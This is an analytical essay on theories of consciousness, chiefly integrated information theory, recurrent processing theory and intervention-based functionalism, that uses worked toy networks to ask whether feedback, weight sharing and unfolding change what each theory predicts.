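In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) list the properties that they think every possible experience has, then look for a physical counterpart to each. One of these properties is unity. Someone who sees a bed against a white wall has a single experience, not one of the left half of the scene and another of the right. The physical counterpart of unity is *integration*, which means that a system's present state constrains the system's own past and future more than the system's parts do separately.

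The calculation begins with a table of transition probabilities, which has one row for each possible state of the network and one column for each possible next state. Four units that can each be on or off have 16 possible states, so their table has 16 rows and 16 columns. To fill in a row, an experimenter sets every unit to the values for that row, lets the network update once, and records the result, repeating this enough times to estimate the probabilities. Each row therefore comes from a state intervention. Watching an undisturbed network wouldn't be enough, because it might never enter some of its states.

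IIT next finds the previous state and the next state that the current state makes most likely compared with chance. It then divides the system into parts, replaces the signals between them with random noise, and measures how much less the current state constrains the past and the future. The noise can replace signals into a part, out of it, or both. IIT calculates the loss of constraint separately for the past and the future and uses the smaller one. The system's *integrated information*, φ, is the loss at the least damaging cut, allowing for the number of connections each cut severs.

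If some part of a system only sends signals to the rest, or only receives them, cutting it off loses no integrated information. So φ is zero unless every unit can influence every other, directly or through intermediate units. The analysis holds units outside the system fixed in their current states. When candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ counts, and IIT calls it a *complex*. A second quantity, capital Φ, adds up the contributions from all the subsets of a complex and the relations between them. According to IIT, Φ is the amount of consciousness.

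### The parity network and the chain

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built two small networks that give the same outputs but have different values of φ. The first consists of four *parity units*. Each takes input from the other three and should turn on if an odd number of them are on. The four units follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85.

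Suppose that only unit 1 is on. It sees no active inputs, so it should turn off, while the other three each see one and should turn on. All four get it right with probability 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.85 = 0.44, which is the largest entry in that row of the table. The least damaging cut replaces the inputs of unit 1, the least reliable unit, with noise. Unit 1 is then right only half the time, and the probability of the correct next state falls to 0.28. IIT multiplies the original probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

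φ = 0.44 × log₂(0.78 / 0.50) = 0.28 bits.

The loss for the past is the same, and so is the result for every other starting state.

The second network is a chain of four units. The first unit turns on or off at random, and each of the others copies the unit before it with a reliability of 0.697. Nothing feeds into the first unit, so cutting its inputs changes nothing and φ is zero.

The experimenter sets unit 1 in either network, waits for two updates, and reads the output from unit 1 of the parity network or unit 3 of the chain. Without errors, two updates of the parity network return every unit to its starting value. Its output differs from the input only if an odd number of these four updates go wrong: the first updates of units 2, 3 and 4, and the second update of unit 1. In the chain, the output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong. The probability of a match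 is 57.8% in both networks, whatever the starting values of the other units.

The equivalence depends on the delay. After one update, the probability that unit 1 of the parity network is on can differ by 48 percentage points from the probability that unit 2 of the chain is on. After three updates, unit 1's probability differs from that of unit 4 of the chain by at most 7 points.

Recording unit 2 after the first update can distinguish the networks, which no number of input–output trials at the two-update delay can do. If exactly one of units 3 and 4 starts on, unit 2 tends to become the opposite of unit 1 in the parity network and to copy unit 1 in the chain. He and colleagues calculated that, with a sensor that misreads one trial in ten, about 17 trials would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the parity network if that network is the true one. Recording all four units would reduce this to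 about four trials.

Internal recordings aren't always enough to determine φ. If an experimenter can never record one of the four parity units, networks with φ values as different as 0 and 1.13 bits can produce identical recordings of the other three after one update.

The chain reaches the same output as the parity network by a different computation, so it is not an untied copy. He and colleagues also describe a more faithful unfolding. For two updates it has 12 units in three layers, and each unit in the later layers follows the same rule as the unit it replaces. The first layer has no inputs, so φ is again zero. They prove that every network of this general type can be unfolded this way for any fixed number of updates.

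### Coin counters

Albantakis and colleagues describe three circuits that match even more closely. Each could control a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. Each has three on–off units and cycles through eight states, one per coin. The circuits represent the same count with different patterns of on and off units, so they need different wiring.

| Circuit | φ | Φ | Result under IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
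| First | 2 | 21.01 | One complex with many internal relations |
| Second | 2 | 3.64 | One complex with few internal relations |
| Third | 0 | None for the whole | Splits into two small complexes |

In the third circuit, unit A influences units B and C but they don't influence it. Unlike an untied copy, this circuit can keep counting forever, because its units keep their states between coins. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that systems that do the same things can differ in what they experience.

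In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) designed similar tollbooth circuits, one with feedback and one without, and drew the opposite conclusion. They argue that a test of IIT needs some way of inferring whether a circuit is conscious. If we infer it from the abstract sequence of states and outputs, the circuits should be equally conscious, so IIT is already false. If we infer it from the pattern of bits, we are using the same information that IIT uses for its prediction, so the inference can never contradict the prediction and IIT is unfalsifiable.

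### The unfolding argument

The best-known version of this objection comes from Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*. It has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which ultimately depend on people's reports of their experience.
2. For every recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same input–output function, and the reverse.
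3. If two systems have the same input–output function, no experiment can distinguish them without measuring their internal workings.
4. Measurements of brain activity can't serve as indicators of consciousness from the outset, because the brain basis of consciousness is what the science is trying to discover.

Suppose a recurrent system reports seeing a figure, and a feedforward system gives the same report in the same circumstances. If IIT's proponents accept that both are conscious, their theory is false. If they insist that only the recurrent one is conscious, they need a reason, and the third and fourth premises imply that no experiment can provide one. Doerig and colleagues therefore conclude that theories of this kind are either false or outside science. They say the same of recurrent processing theory, which links consciousness to feedback in the brain.

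They argue that brain stimulation doesn't avoid the problem, because an electrode only adds another input. The problem also isn't limited to feedforward systems, since they show how to implement any input–output function with zero φ or arbitrarily high φ. So evidence that φ falls during sleep would not support IIT, because some other possible system behaves like a sleeping person and has a high φ.

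*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) extends the worry beyond IIT. To test a theory of consciousness, a researcher compares the experience the theory predicts with the one the subject reports. If we can replace the subject's internal workings so that the prediction changes but the report stays the same, the theory must be wrong about the original system, the altered one, or both.

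### Replies, and an answer to them

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, argue that the unfolding argument would also imply that functionalism is either false or unscientific, although Doerig and colleagues regard themselves as functionalists. Usher and colleagues use Ned Block's thought experiment about Blockhead, a robot that behaves exactly like a person by looking up every response in an enormous table. Functionalists hold that mental states depend on the information processing behind behaviour, so they can deny that Blockhead has a mind. But no purely behavioural experiment can distinguish Blockhead from a person.

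This objection is strong because it rules out most theories that don't define consciousness by behaviour, but it doesn't show which premise is wrong. Usher and colleagues reject the restriction on evidence. They want researchers to combine neural, behavioural and first-person evidence, and to test theories on humans before applying them to very different systems.

IIT's proponents already work roughly this way. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, describe experiments in which a magnetic pulse stimulates the brain. When people are conscious, the pulse sets off a complex pattern of activity across the cortex. In deep sleep and under several anaesthetics, the response stays local or becomes stereotyped. They propose to build confidence in the theory in cases where we already know who is conscious, and then extend it to cases where we don't.

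Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, adds that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience. Nobody could make that check for an unfolded duplicate that gave the same reports.

He and colleagues reply that the unfolding argument shows only that behaviour can't distinguish between implementations, since a recording from inside the system can. This is correct, but the third premise already includes an exception for internal measurements. The 17 trials identify which network is being tested, but under the fourth premise the recording can't settle whether that network is conscious. Kanai and Ma reply differently, by comparing how the original and the unfolded system respond to interventions.

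In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue that if a system's reports would be the same with or without consciousness, then consciousness has no effect on the reports and we can't trust them. But IIT starts from such reports, so anyone who accepts the theory has to reject its foundations. Usher and colleagues describe a newer version of the unfolding argument by Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, in which a computer simulation of a person's brain controls a robot. No test of the robot's behaviour would distinguish it from the person, so the argument no longer needs a feedforward network.

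A defender of IIT could respond that human reports might be good evidence in humans and worthless in an unfolded duplicate, just as a thermometer is trustworthy even though somebody could build a fake that showed the same readings. This response requires a connection between experience and report like the one that makes a thermometer trustworthy, which is that the temperature moves the mercury. It is hard to see what that connection would be if the same behaviour can occur with no experience at all.

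### One weight store or several

The whole dispute is about feedback. A weight-tied loop and its untied copy differ in both feedback and the number of weight stores. To isolate the effect of the stores, we have to keep the units, connections and weight values the same.

Two machines each have four parity units with a reliability of 0.80. In one machine, all the units read this number from a single store, and in the other, each unit has its own store. Setting the units to any of the 16 states gives the same probabilities for the next state in both machines, so the two have the same transition table. IIT calculates everything from that table and the current state, so φ, Φ and the predicted experience are also the same. The formula from He and colleagues gives a φ of 1.11 bits for both.

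This is much higher than the earlier 0.28 bits because IIT uses the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection but reports the total loss. In the earlier network, that cut severed the three inputs of the weakest unit. When all four units are equally reliable, cutting the inputs of all four loses the same amount per connection as cutting those of one. IIT's rule for such ties is to use the cut with the larger total loss, which here is four times the loss from cutting one unit's inputs.

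The same formula gives φ after a change to one store. Both machines start with a φ of 1.11. Lowering the single shared number to 0.79 reduces φ to 1.03, while lowering one of the four separate numbers to 0.79 makes that unit the weakest and reduces φ to 0.27.

The predicted experience may change much less than this drop suggests, because IIT identifies an experience with the full causal structure, not with φ alone. In a similar case, He and colleagues found that a tiny decrease in one unit's reliability lowered φ from 1.13 to 0.33 bits but changed the full structure by only 0.02%. In either machine, the theory also assigns an experience to the network as it is now, so the calculation doesn't include how φ would respond to a new weight.

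The same reasoning applies to weights that a loop shares between passes. A recurrent network that reads a separate but equal weight on each pass needs a counter to select the right store, but the counter does not change the table while the weights are equal. A feedforward stack has zero φ whether its layers share one store or use several. IIT can therefore count a physical loop as conscious and its untied copy as unconscious, but only because the loop has feedback.

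IIT's critics agree that the number of stores is irrelevant, though for different reasons. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) proposes that a measure of consciousness should give the same value to any two systems whose state transitions have the same abstract pattern. Two machines with identical tables have the same pattern, so they should get the same value. In their later paper, Hanson and Walker also point out that Φ does not depend on how a circuit implements its units' update rules, so building the same rules from different kinds of logic gate leaves it unchanged.

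A loop in a language model doesn't automatically have a high φ, because IIT analyses the physical chip, not the network the program describes. Tononi and Koch expect that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. Albantakis cites a toy model of a computer whose causal structure differs fundamentally from that of the small integrated system it simulates. The comparison of loops and copies is therefore clearest in circuits where every unit is a separate physical component.

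### Counting weights as units

Someone who thinks the number of stores matters could object that the table leaves out the stores. In IIT, anything we can observe and manipulate can be a candidate unit, and a memory cell seems to qualify. If we add the stores as units, the one-store machine has five units and the four-store machine has eight, so their tables are no longer the same.

IIT's rules appear to rule out this move. The argument below is derived from the theory, whose proponents do not themselves state this result about weights.

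Suppose the network reads the memory cell but never writes to it, so the cell affects the other units but none of them affects it. Replacing the cell's inputs from the rest of the system with noise changes nothing, because it has no such inputs. Any candidate system that contains the cell and at least one other unit therefore has a φ of zero, so the cell cannot belong to a complex with other units. IIT treats it as part of the background and fixes it at its current value, which leaves the original four units with their original table. IIT excludes four separate cells for the same reason.

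The cell's present value depends on its earlier value, but this connects the cell only to itself. At most, the cell could form a complex by itself.

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), which presents an earlier version of the theory called IIT 3.0, has an example with the same structure. A light detector affects an output unit, but nothing in the system affects the detector, so the two don't form a complex. Tononi and Koch likewise require a mechanism to have inputs that can influence its state, and a read-only weight has no such inputs.

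A noisy store makes the tables differ only if the description leaves the store out. Suppose the stored reliability flickers between 0.7 and 0.9, spending half its time at each. Two units with separate stores are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they share a store, they always have the same reliability as each other, and the probability is the average of 0.49 and 0.81, which is 0.65. But the shared version violates IIT's assumption that units update independently given the previous state of the whole system, so a complete description has to include the store. Since the store is read-only, it again becomes background, and fixing it at its current value removes the difference.

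In IIT, some changes that never take place still affect Φ. Albantakis and colleagues analyse a network of five units in which unit E can be on, off, or permanently fixed in the off position. Φ is 10.79 when E is on and somewhat higher when E is off. Fixing E in the off position lowers Φ to 3.31 and shrinks the complex to four units, because E could no longer have been on. Φ therefore depends on unrealised changes in the states of units inside a complex. It doesn't depend on unrealised changes in read-only weights because those weights are never inside a complex.

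### Networks that write to their own weights

The derivation fails if the network's activity changes its weights while it runs, as activity in a brain changes the connections between neurons. The memory cell then has causes as well as effects inside the system, and it could form a complex with the units. The number of stores could also matter, because activity in any unit that shares a store can change it for all of them, while a change to a unit's own store stays local at first. The transition tables differ between the two cases, and φ may differ too, but we would have to calculate it for the particular network to know which is higher.

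Writing to a weight is not enough to make it part of a complex, because only the candidate system with the highest φ is a complex. Albantakis and colleagues give an example of six integrated units in which a group of four has a slightly higher φ and so excludes the other two. Weights that change slowly are especially likely to be excluded. They hardly respond to the network's activity over a single pass, so cutting their inputs makes very little difference.

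Learning can also add feedback to a feedforward stack. In ordinary training, an error at the output changes the weights of the early layers, and those weights affect the next output. If the circuits that calculate the changes belong to the same physical system, activity in the last layer can affect the first layer through the weights. An untied copy that learns continuously could then have a positive φ, even though its φ would be zero if its weights were frozen.

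## A model of vision with and without shared weights: recurrent processing theory

Recurrent processing theory also ties consciousness to feedback, but it has no formula like φ for deciding which systems qualify. Its proponents study brains, where returning signals reach the same neurons through the same synapses. A machine can repeat an operation without sending anything back to the same place, so anyone who applies the theory to machines has to choose what counts as feedback. A small model of vision illustrates the options.

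### From a recurrent network to a "super-model"

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte start with three groups of units, which they call areas because they resemble the areas of the visual cortex. An image enters area 1, which sends its output to area 2, which sends its output to area 3. They then add *lateral* connections, through which an area receives its own earlier output, and *feedback* connections from higher areas to lower ones. In the first time step, signals travel only upward, from area 1 to area 3. In every later step, the areas update again in the same order, also using activations from the previous step.

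Suppose that each area has one bundle of lateral connections, and that areas 2 and 3 each send one bundle to the area below. With the three upward bundles, that makes eight. Unrolling three time steps in space gives nine areas joined by 19 bundles: nine upward, six lateral and four feedback. Every bundle now points forward, because a feedback connection runs from a higher area in one step to a lower area in the next. Many bundles are duplicates, so the 19 contain only eight different sets of weights.

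The last change lets the duplicates differ. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte call the result a feedforward "super-model". It can also have connections with no counterpart in the recurrent network, such as one from area 1 in the first step directly to area 3 in the third.

| Version | Areas | Bundles of connections | Bundles that can change separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 3 | 8 | 8 |
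| Unrolled in space, with duplicates kept equal | 9 | 19 | 8 |
| Untied copy | 9 | 19 | 19 |
| Super-model with every possible forward connection | 9 | 45 | 45 |

The untied copy is one setting of the super-model, in which the duplicates happen to be equal and the extra connections have zero weight. Training would normally move the super-model away from that setting.

### Why a brain would reuse its circuits

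Each further time step adds three areas and eight bundles to the unrolled network but nothing to the recurrent one. After ten steps, the unrolled network has 30 areas and 75 bundles. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that an animal has to grow all this tissue and supply it with energy. It must also set the strength of every synapse, either by learning from limited experience or through a genome of limited capacity. An unrolled network can therefore be mathematically equivalent to a brain circuit and still be far too big to fit in the animal's head.

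Reusing units saves space and energy, while reusing weights leaves fewer weights to learn. In a brain, reusing one means reusing the other, because a synapse's strength is a property of the synapse itself. A signal that returns through the same synapse is weighted the same way, unless the synapse has changed in the meantime. Computers store weights in memory, separately from the units that use them, so an engineer can reuse either one without the other.

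Reuse only helps if repeating the same operation is useful. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte give the example of finding an object's outline. There are too many possible outlines for the brain to store a template of each, but a simple local rule covers most of them. The rule is that neighbouring edges probably belong together if they meet at a shallow angle. Applying it once joins the obvious pairs, and later applications use those pairs as context for the doubtful ones.

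Some kinds of perception can be unrolled only for a limited time. An animal tracking a moving object can predict the object's next position, correct the prediction with what it sees, and repeat this for as long as it watches. A feedforward equivalent would need a new set of areas for every moment, and any finite version loses whatever happened before its first layer.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept that a feedforward network might do as well as a recurrent one on any of the vision tasks they review. One comparison they propose would give the feedforward network the same paths from input to output but separate weights at each step, which would isolate the effect of sharing weights. Liao and Poggio's results suggest that this effect may be small in vision. When they made the layers of a deep network share weights, it performed about as well on standard image tests as the version without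 sharing, with far fewer weights.

### The theory and its evidence

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed recurrent processing theory to explain conscious vision. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) summarises it in a survey of theories that might apply to machines. When an image reaches the eye, a first sweep of activity passes up through the visual areas and extracts features such as edges, without producing conscious experience. If the stimulus is strong or important enough, higher areas send signals back to lower ones. Lamme holds that this exchange produces an organised scene, with objects separated from their background, and that the scene is then conscious. The exchange can stay within the visual areas, whereas rival theories also require the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to take part.

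Part of the evidence comes from *backward masking*, in which an experimenter flashes a picture and quickly follows it with a second one, the mask. People often report seeing only the mask, although the first picture can still affect how they respond. On Lamme's interpretation, the mask disrupted the feedback but not the first sweep. Experiments that disturb the visual cortex with magnetic pulses provide similar evidence. Lamme's supporters argue against the rival theories by citing patients with prefrontal damage who still seem to see consciously. They also argue that prefrontal activity in other experiments may come from the task of reporting. Both points are disputed.

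Chandaria and colleagues also object that feedback is everywhere in the brain, including in circuits that nobody associates with consciousness. The theory therefore needs to specify which feedback matters.

Even if all the evidence is sound, we can't infer from it what would matter in a machine. A mask or a magnetic pulse changes activity at a chosen moment, so it is a rough kind of state intervention. The recurrent vision network and its untied copy would respond identically if the mask entered at corresponding steps. Permanent damage would affect them differently, because destroying area 2 in the recurrent network removes it from every step, while destroying one of its three duplicates in the untied copy removes it from only one. But we can't make this comparison in humans, because nobody has an unrolled brain.

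### Algorithmic and implementational recurrence

Butlin and colleagues distinguish two properties that Lamme's theory might require. *Algorithmic recurrence* means that a system applies the same operation repeatedly. *Implementational recurrence* means that feedback loops carry information through the same physical units repeatedly. The recurrent vision network has both if each of its units is a physical component. Its unrolled version has only algorithmic recurrence.

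Doerig and colleagues used the unfolding argument against Lamme's theory, which they took to require implementational recurrence. Lamme has since told Butlin and colleagues that the weaker, algorithmic reading is also possible. As Albantakis notes, only that reading is compatible with *computational functionalism*, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. The algorithmic reading also protects the theory from the unfolding argument, at least when the feedforward substitute repeats the original's operations, though a substitute that reached the same outputs by another method would still be a problem.

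Butlin and colleagues list algorithmic recurrence as an indicator of consciousness, a property that makes a system a better candidate. They don't treat it as sufficient. If it were, the one-unit network worked by hand earlier would count as conscious, because it applies the same operation three times. That network fails a second indicator from the same theory, which requires a system to represent an organised scene, because a single number can't represent one.

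The algorithmic reading may still count too much as recurrence. Real neurons take time to respond, so a simulation of a purely feedforward brain circuit has to advance in small steps, and each neuron's next state depends partly on its present one. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte observe that such a simulation contains loops even though the circuit has none. Because the simulation applies the same update repeatedly, it seems to meet the algorithmic definition of recurrence. The first sweep of vision would then count as recurrent, although it is purely feedforward and Lamme holds that it is unconscious. Supporters of the algorithmic reading can avoid this result by requiring the repetition to pass information from higher stages of processing to lower ones.

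### Does "the same weights" mean one store?

Butlin and colleagues describe a feedforward network with algorithmic recurrence as having "multiple layers with shared weights" in their main text and "layers with the same weights" in their glossary. The first phrase could mean that all the layers read their weights from one store. The second is just as true of an untied copy, whose layers have separate stores with equal contents.

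Their general definition favours the view that equal values are enough to make two operations the same. If w₁ and w₂ are both 0.5, then multiplying by w₁ is the same operation as multiplying by w₂, wherever the numbers are kept. Their account of algorithms has the same consequence, because it identifies the algorithm a system implements by the transitions the system is disposed to make between its states. A loop and its untied copy make the same transitions from every state for the chosen number of passes. How they would respond to a new weight isn't among those transitions, unless the algorithm includes learning.

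The copy performs several operations that happen to match, whereas the loop repeats one. That difference is real, but it is one of implementation. Suppose an engineer speeds up a loop by running each pass on a different chip, and gives every chip its own copy of the weights. The program hasn't changed, and it would be strange to say its algorithm is no longer recurrent.

If equal weight values are enough for algorithmic recurrence, an untied copy is recurrent until one of its weights changes. Raising the second weight of the three-pass copy from 0.5 to 0.501 moves the output from 1.875 to 1.87575. Strictly speaking, the second pass now performs a different operation, so the copy is no longer recurrent. But it is hard to believe that consciousness could depend on such a change when the activity is almost the same.

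A more plausible rule would accept nearly equal weights, but it would need a threshold for how close they must be. The layers of an ordinary transformer all perform the same kinds of step with very different weights, and Butlin and colleagues deny that transformers are recurrent. Depth-grown language models fall in between, since their duplicated layers start equal and then diverge. The lack of a sharp boundary isn't a serious problem, because Butlin and colleagues allow that consciousness may come in degrees or have borderline cases.

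They have a second argument for algorithmic recurrence, but it supports a different conclusion. They argue that nobody could experience a bird's flight as movement without keeping information about where the bird was a moment ago and using it in the present. This requires a system to retain some of its past state, but not to perform the same operation at each moment, so a recurrent network with different weights at every time step could meet the requirement.

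### Two levels of description

Chandaria and colleagues place the two readings in a hierarchy of five levels, which extends a well-known scheme of the vision scientist David Marr:

1. **Behavioural:** what the system does in response to its inputs.
2. **Computational:** the algorithm that turns inputs into outputs.
3. **Intrinsic causal structure:** how the system's physical parts constrain one another.
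4. **Organismic:** how a living body regulates and maintains itself.
5. **Organism–environment:** how the body and its surroundings interact.

Each level describes a system in more detail than the one before it. Two systems can match at the second level and differ at the third, since many physical arrangements can carry out the same algorithm. For any theory of consciousness, Chandaria and colleagues look for the *critical level*, the least detailed one that still includes everything the theory treats as relevant. They put the algorithmic reading of Lamme's theory at the second level and the physical reading at the third.

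Marr's term "computational" can mislead, because he used it for the description of inputs and outputs, which is the first level here. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that computational functionalism could be a claim about either Marr's computational level or his algorithmic one. The choice matters for Lamme's theory. If inputs and outputs were enough, a feedforward network that never repeated an operation would do as well as a recurrent one, and recurrence would not be required.

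Chandaria and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about the algorithmic reading. In their survey of theories, they classify Lamme's as computational and infer from it that purely feedforward networks can't be conscious. Later they accept that a deep enough feedforward network can be algorithmically equivalent to a recurrent one, and that the computational reading should then treat the two alike. These claims are consistent only if the first is about feedforward networks whose layers perform different operations.

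Chandaria and colleagues' physical reading also demands more than implementational recurrence. An indicator at their third level is that parts influence each other simultaneously, "not merely sequential feedback". In the vision network, area 1 acts on area 2, and area 2 acts back on area 1 one step later. Information returns to the same units, but the influence alternates. Neurons in a brain, or circuits that imitate them without a central clock, come closer to simultaneous influence.

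### The four arrangements

The table applies both readings to the four combinations of state and weight storage, on the assumption that every unit is a separate physical component and under the strict rule that a repeated operation must have exactly equal weights.

| Arrangement | Algorithmic recurrence with equal weights | After a lasting change to one store | Implementational recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
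| Same units, one weight store (the weight-tied loop) | Yes | Still yes | Yes |
| Same units, a separate store for each pass | Yes | No | Yes, but disputable once the weights differ |
| New units at every pass, one weight store | Yes | Still yes | No |
| New units at every pass, separate stores (the untied copy) | Yes | No | No |

While the weights are equal, all four arrangements are equivalent on the algorithmic reading, and on the implementation reading they differ only in whether signals return to the same units. The number of weight stores determines whether algorithmic recurrence would survive a change to a weight. That would matter to a mind during an ordinary run only if a theory required recurrence to be robust as well as present, and neither reading requires robustness.

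A description at the third level includes the stores, as physical parts that act on the units. One store acting on three layers is a different causal arrangement from three stores acting on one layer each. But the physical reading of Lamme's theory is about parts that influence one another, and units that only read a store don't influence it. So the difference appears at the theory's critical level but doesn't change its verdict.

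The disputable entry comes from a small mismatch in Butlin and colleagues' definitions of implementational recurrence. Their main text requires only that individual physical neurons process information repeatedly. Their glossary describes it as a way of carrying out algorithmic recurrence, so the operation has to repeat as well. The device that runs a whole feedforward network on one artificial neuron, with new weights each time, is therefore recurrent under the main text's definition but not under the glossary's. The glossary's definition seems better, since otherwise a feedforward sweep could become a candidate for consciousness just by running on very little hardware.

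On an ordinary graphics chip, where no circuit is permanently assigned to one unit, the right-hand column would contain no clear "yes". A looped language model such as Ouro is therefore algorithmically recurrent but not implementationally recurrent in any straightforward sense. The same would be true of an untied copy of Ouro.

Lamme has also suggested that recurrent processing matters because it engages particular chemical mechanisms in the brain, including some that help synapses to change. Butlin and colleagues set this biological reading aside because it would rule out conscious machines. On this reading, how weights are stored could affect the output while the system is running. Suppose that activity in the first pass of the three-pass loop raises the loop's weight from 0.5 to 0.6. The next two passes use the new value, and the output rises from 1.875 to 2.14. If the same change happens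 in the first layer of the untied copy, the output stays at 1.875, because that layer has already run. For this to affect what someone sees, the synapses would have to change within the fraction of a second in which a percept forms.

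## A two-register machine and its unfolded copy: intervention profiles as the test

How a network would respond if its weights changed makes no difference in either integrated information theory or recurrent processing theory. A newer proposal comes closer by making the intervention profile the test of whether two systems could have the same experiences. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai, of the Tokyo company Araya, and the philosopher Shuqin Ma answer the objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. They reply that the comparison is inconclusive until someone says what organisation consciousness requires and whether the simulation has it. Their reply therefore needs an exact account of when two systems have the same organisation.

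### From outputs to interventions

Kanai and Ma's first account, in *Canonical Functionalism* (2026), used only inputs and outputs. It treats two internal states as the same if every sequence of future inputs would produce the same outputs from both. One of their examples is a device that reports whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. It has four internal states, of which a and b report "even" and c and d report "odd". An input of 0 switches the device between a and b, or between c and d, and an input of 1 moves it to the other pair. No sequence of inputs can reveal whether the device started in a or b, or whether it started in c or d, so functionally it has only two states.

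They prove that any two systems that give the same outputs for every possible input sequence reduce to the same states and transitions. A big enough lookup table therefore matches the system it imitates, and so does a feedforward substitute for a recurrent network. Kanai and Ma later decided that this was too coarse. If consciousness depends on feedback, or on one part of a system broadcasting to the rest, a description of outputs alone can't distinguish systems that have these features from systems that don't.

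The new definition adds two lists. One contains the *admissible* interventions, meaning those that count for the comparison, and the other the admissible *readouts*, which are measurements of one or more variables inside or outside the system. A state's role is then the complete record of what each readout J would show over time, after each intervention a and with each sequence of later inputs ω. Two states x and x* are the same only if their roles agree throughout:

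ρ(x)(a, ω, J) = ρ(x*)(a, ω, J) for every a, ω and J.

Kanai and Ma call the result a *mechanism-enriched canonical structure*. If someone can measure the even-or-odd device's internal state, the device has four states again. If ordinary inputs are the only interventions and the final output is the only readout, the new definition reduces to the old one.

Two systems have the same organisation if their states, inputs, interventions and readouts can be matched one to one so that each intervention has corresponding effects in both. Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this organisation, then systems that share it have the same conscious properties. They say the proof is almost immediate. The substantive parts of the argument are the assumption about consciousness and the definition of "same organisation", which they illustrate with a very small machine.

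### The machine and a short run

A *register* is a small store that holds a value until something overwrites it. The machine has two registers, x and y, which each hold 0 or 1, and at each step it receives an input u, also 0 or 1. The new values, marked with a prime, are

x′ = y and y′ = x XOR u.

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Both registers update at the same time, and x is the output.

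Both registers start at 0, and the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 0. In the first update, x takes the old value of y, which is 0, and y becomes 0 XOR 1 = 1. In the second, x takes that 1, and y becomes 0 XOR 1 = 1 again. The table shows the whole run and then the outputs after two different interventions on y.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input u | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
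| Register y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output x if someone sets y to 0 at step 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output x if someone holds y at 0 from step 1 on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unfolded copy spreads the same run over ten nodes, x₀ and y₀ to x₄ and y₄. Each node receives one value and keeps it. The copy gives the same outputs, and setting node y₁ to 0 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, as the single change to register y did.

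Kanai and Ma find a difference when y is held at 0. In the register machine, this requires intervening on one component. No single node in the copy has the same effect. Setting y₁ alone to 0 leaves two 1s in the output, and setting y₁ and y₂ leaves one. An experimenter has to set y₁, y₂ and y₃ to get the row of zeros. Readouts differ in the same way, because one register always contains the current value of y, while in the copy that value is in a different node at each step.

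Kanai and Ma conclude that the two machines have different mechanism-enriched structures, even though their outputs agree, because their interventions and readouts don't match one to one. This is their reply to the unfolding argument, which establishes only that the outputs agree. A theory that requires a persistent recurrent component can consistently deny that the copy has what the original has.

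### From registers to gates

Kanai and Ma don't discuss shared weights or gates, so the extension that follows is not theirs. Give the XOR gate a stored setting k:

y′ = x XOR u XOR k.

When k is 0 the machine works as before, and when k is 1 the gate inverts its result. k acts like a weight, since the machine reads it at every step and never writes to it. The register machine has one gate and one k, while the unfolded copy has a separate gate for each step, each with its own k.

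With the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, changing the shared k to 1 before the run makes every output 0. Changing only the copy's first gate gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the copy matches the register machine only if all its gates change together. The interventions on y happen to give the same outputs with these inputs, but changing a gate isn't the same as fixing a register. If every input is 0, holding y at 0 gives only zeros, while the inverted gate gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0.

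Engineers who test chips for defects rely on this relationship. Tahoori (2010), in *Test Generation for Sequential Circuits*, notes that one fault in a circuit with memory corresponds to many faults in the unrolled version. Hamdioui, in *Sequential Circuit Test Generation*, works through an adder that uses one set of gates for every digit and keeps the carry in memory. To detect a signal that is stuck at 0, the tester must feed in a pair of 1s twice, first to put a 1 in the carry memory and then to expose the fault. To plan the test, engineers draw the gates twice and put the fault in both drawings, because the real gate was already broken when the first pair arrived. An adder with separate gates for each digit could have the fault in only one set.

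### When is a clamp one intervention?

Kanai and Ma's argument works only if holding a register at 0 counts as one intervention. It could equally be a series of interventions that set y to 0 at step 1, again at step 2 and again at step 3. Each entry in their own list of admissible interventions for this machine likewise sets a variable at a particular time t.

The two machines respond identically when each intervention specifies its time step. Setting y at step 2 in the register machine corresponds to setting the node y₂ in the copy. Two registers over five steps give ten places to intervene, and the experimenter can leave each one alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, including the sustained clamp, and each has the same effect in both machines.

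Each readout must also be tied to a step. At step 4, the copy's node y₁ still holds its value, but the register machine has already overwritten that value. The two therefore match only if a readout at step 4 covers only the nodes for step 4. As with any unfolded network, the comparison also has to end when the copy runs out of nodes.

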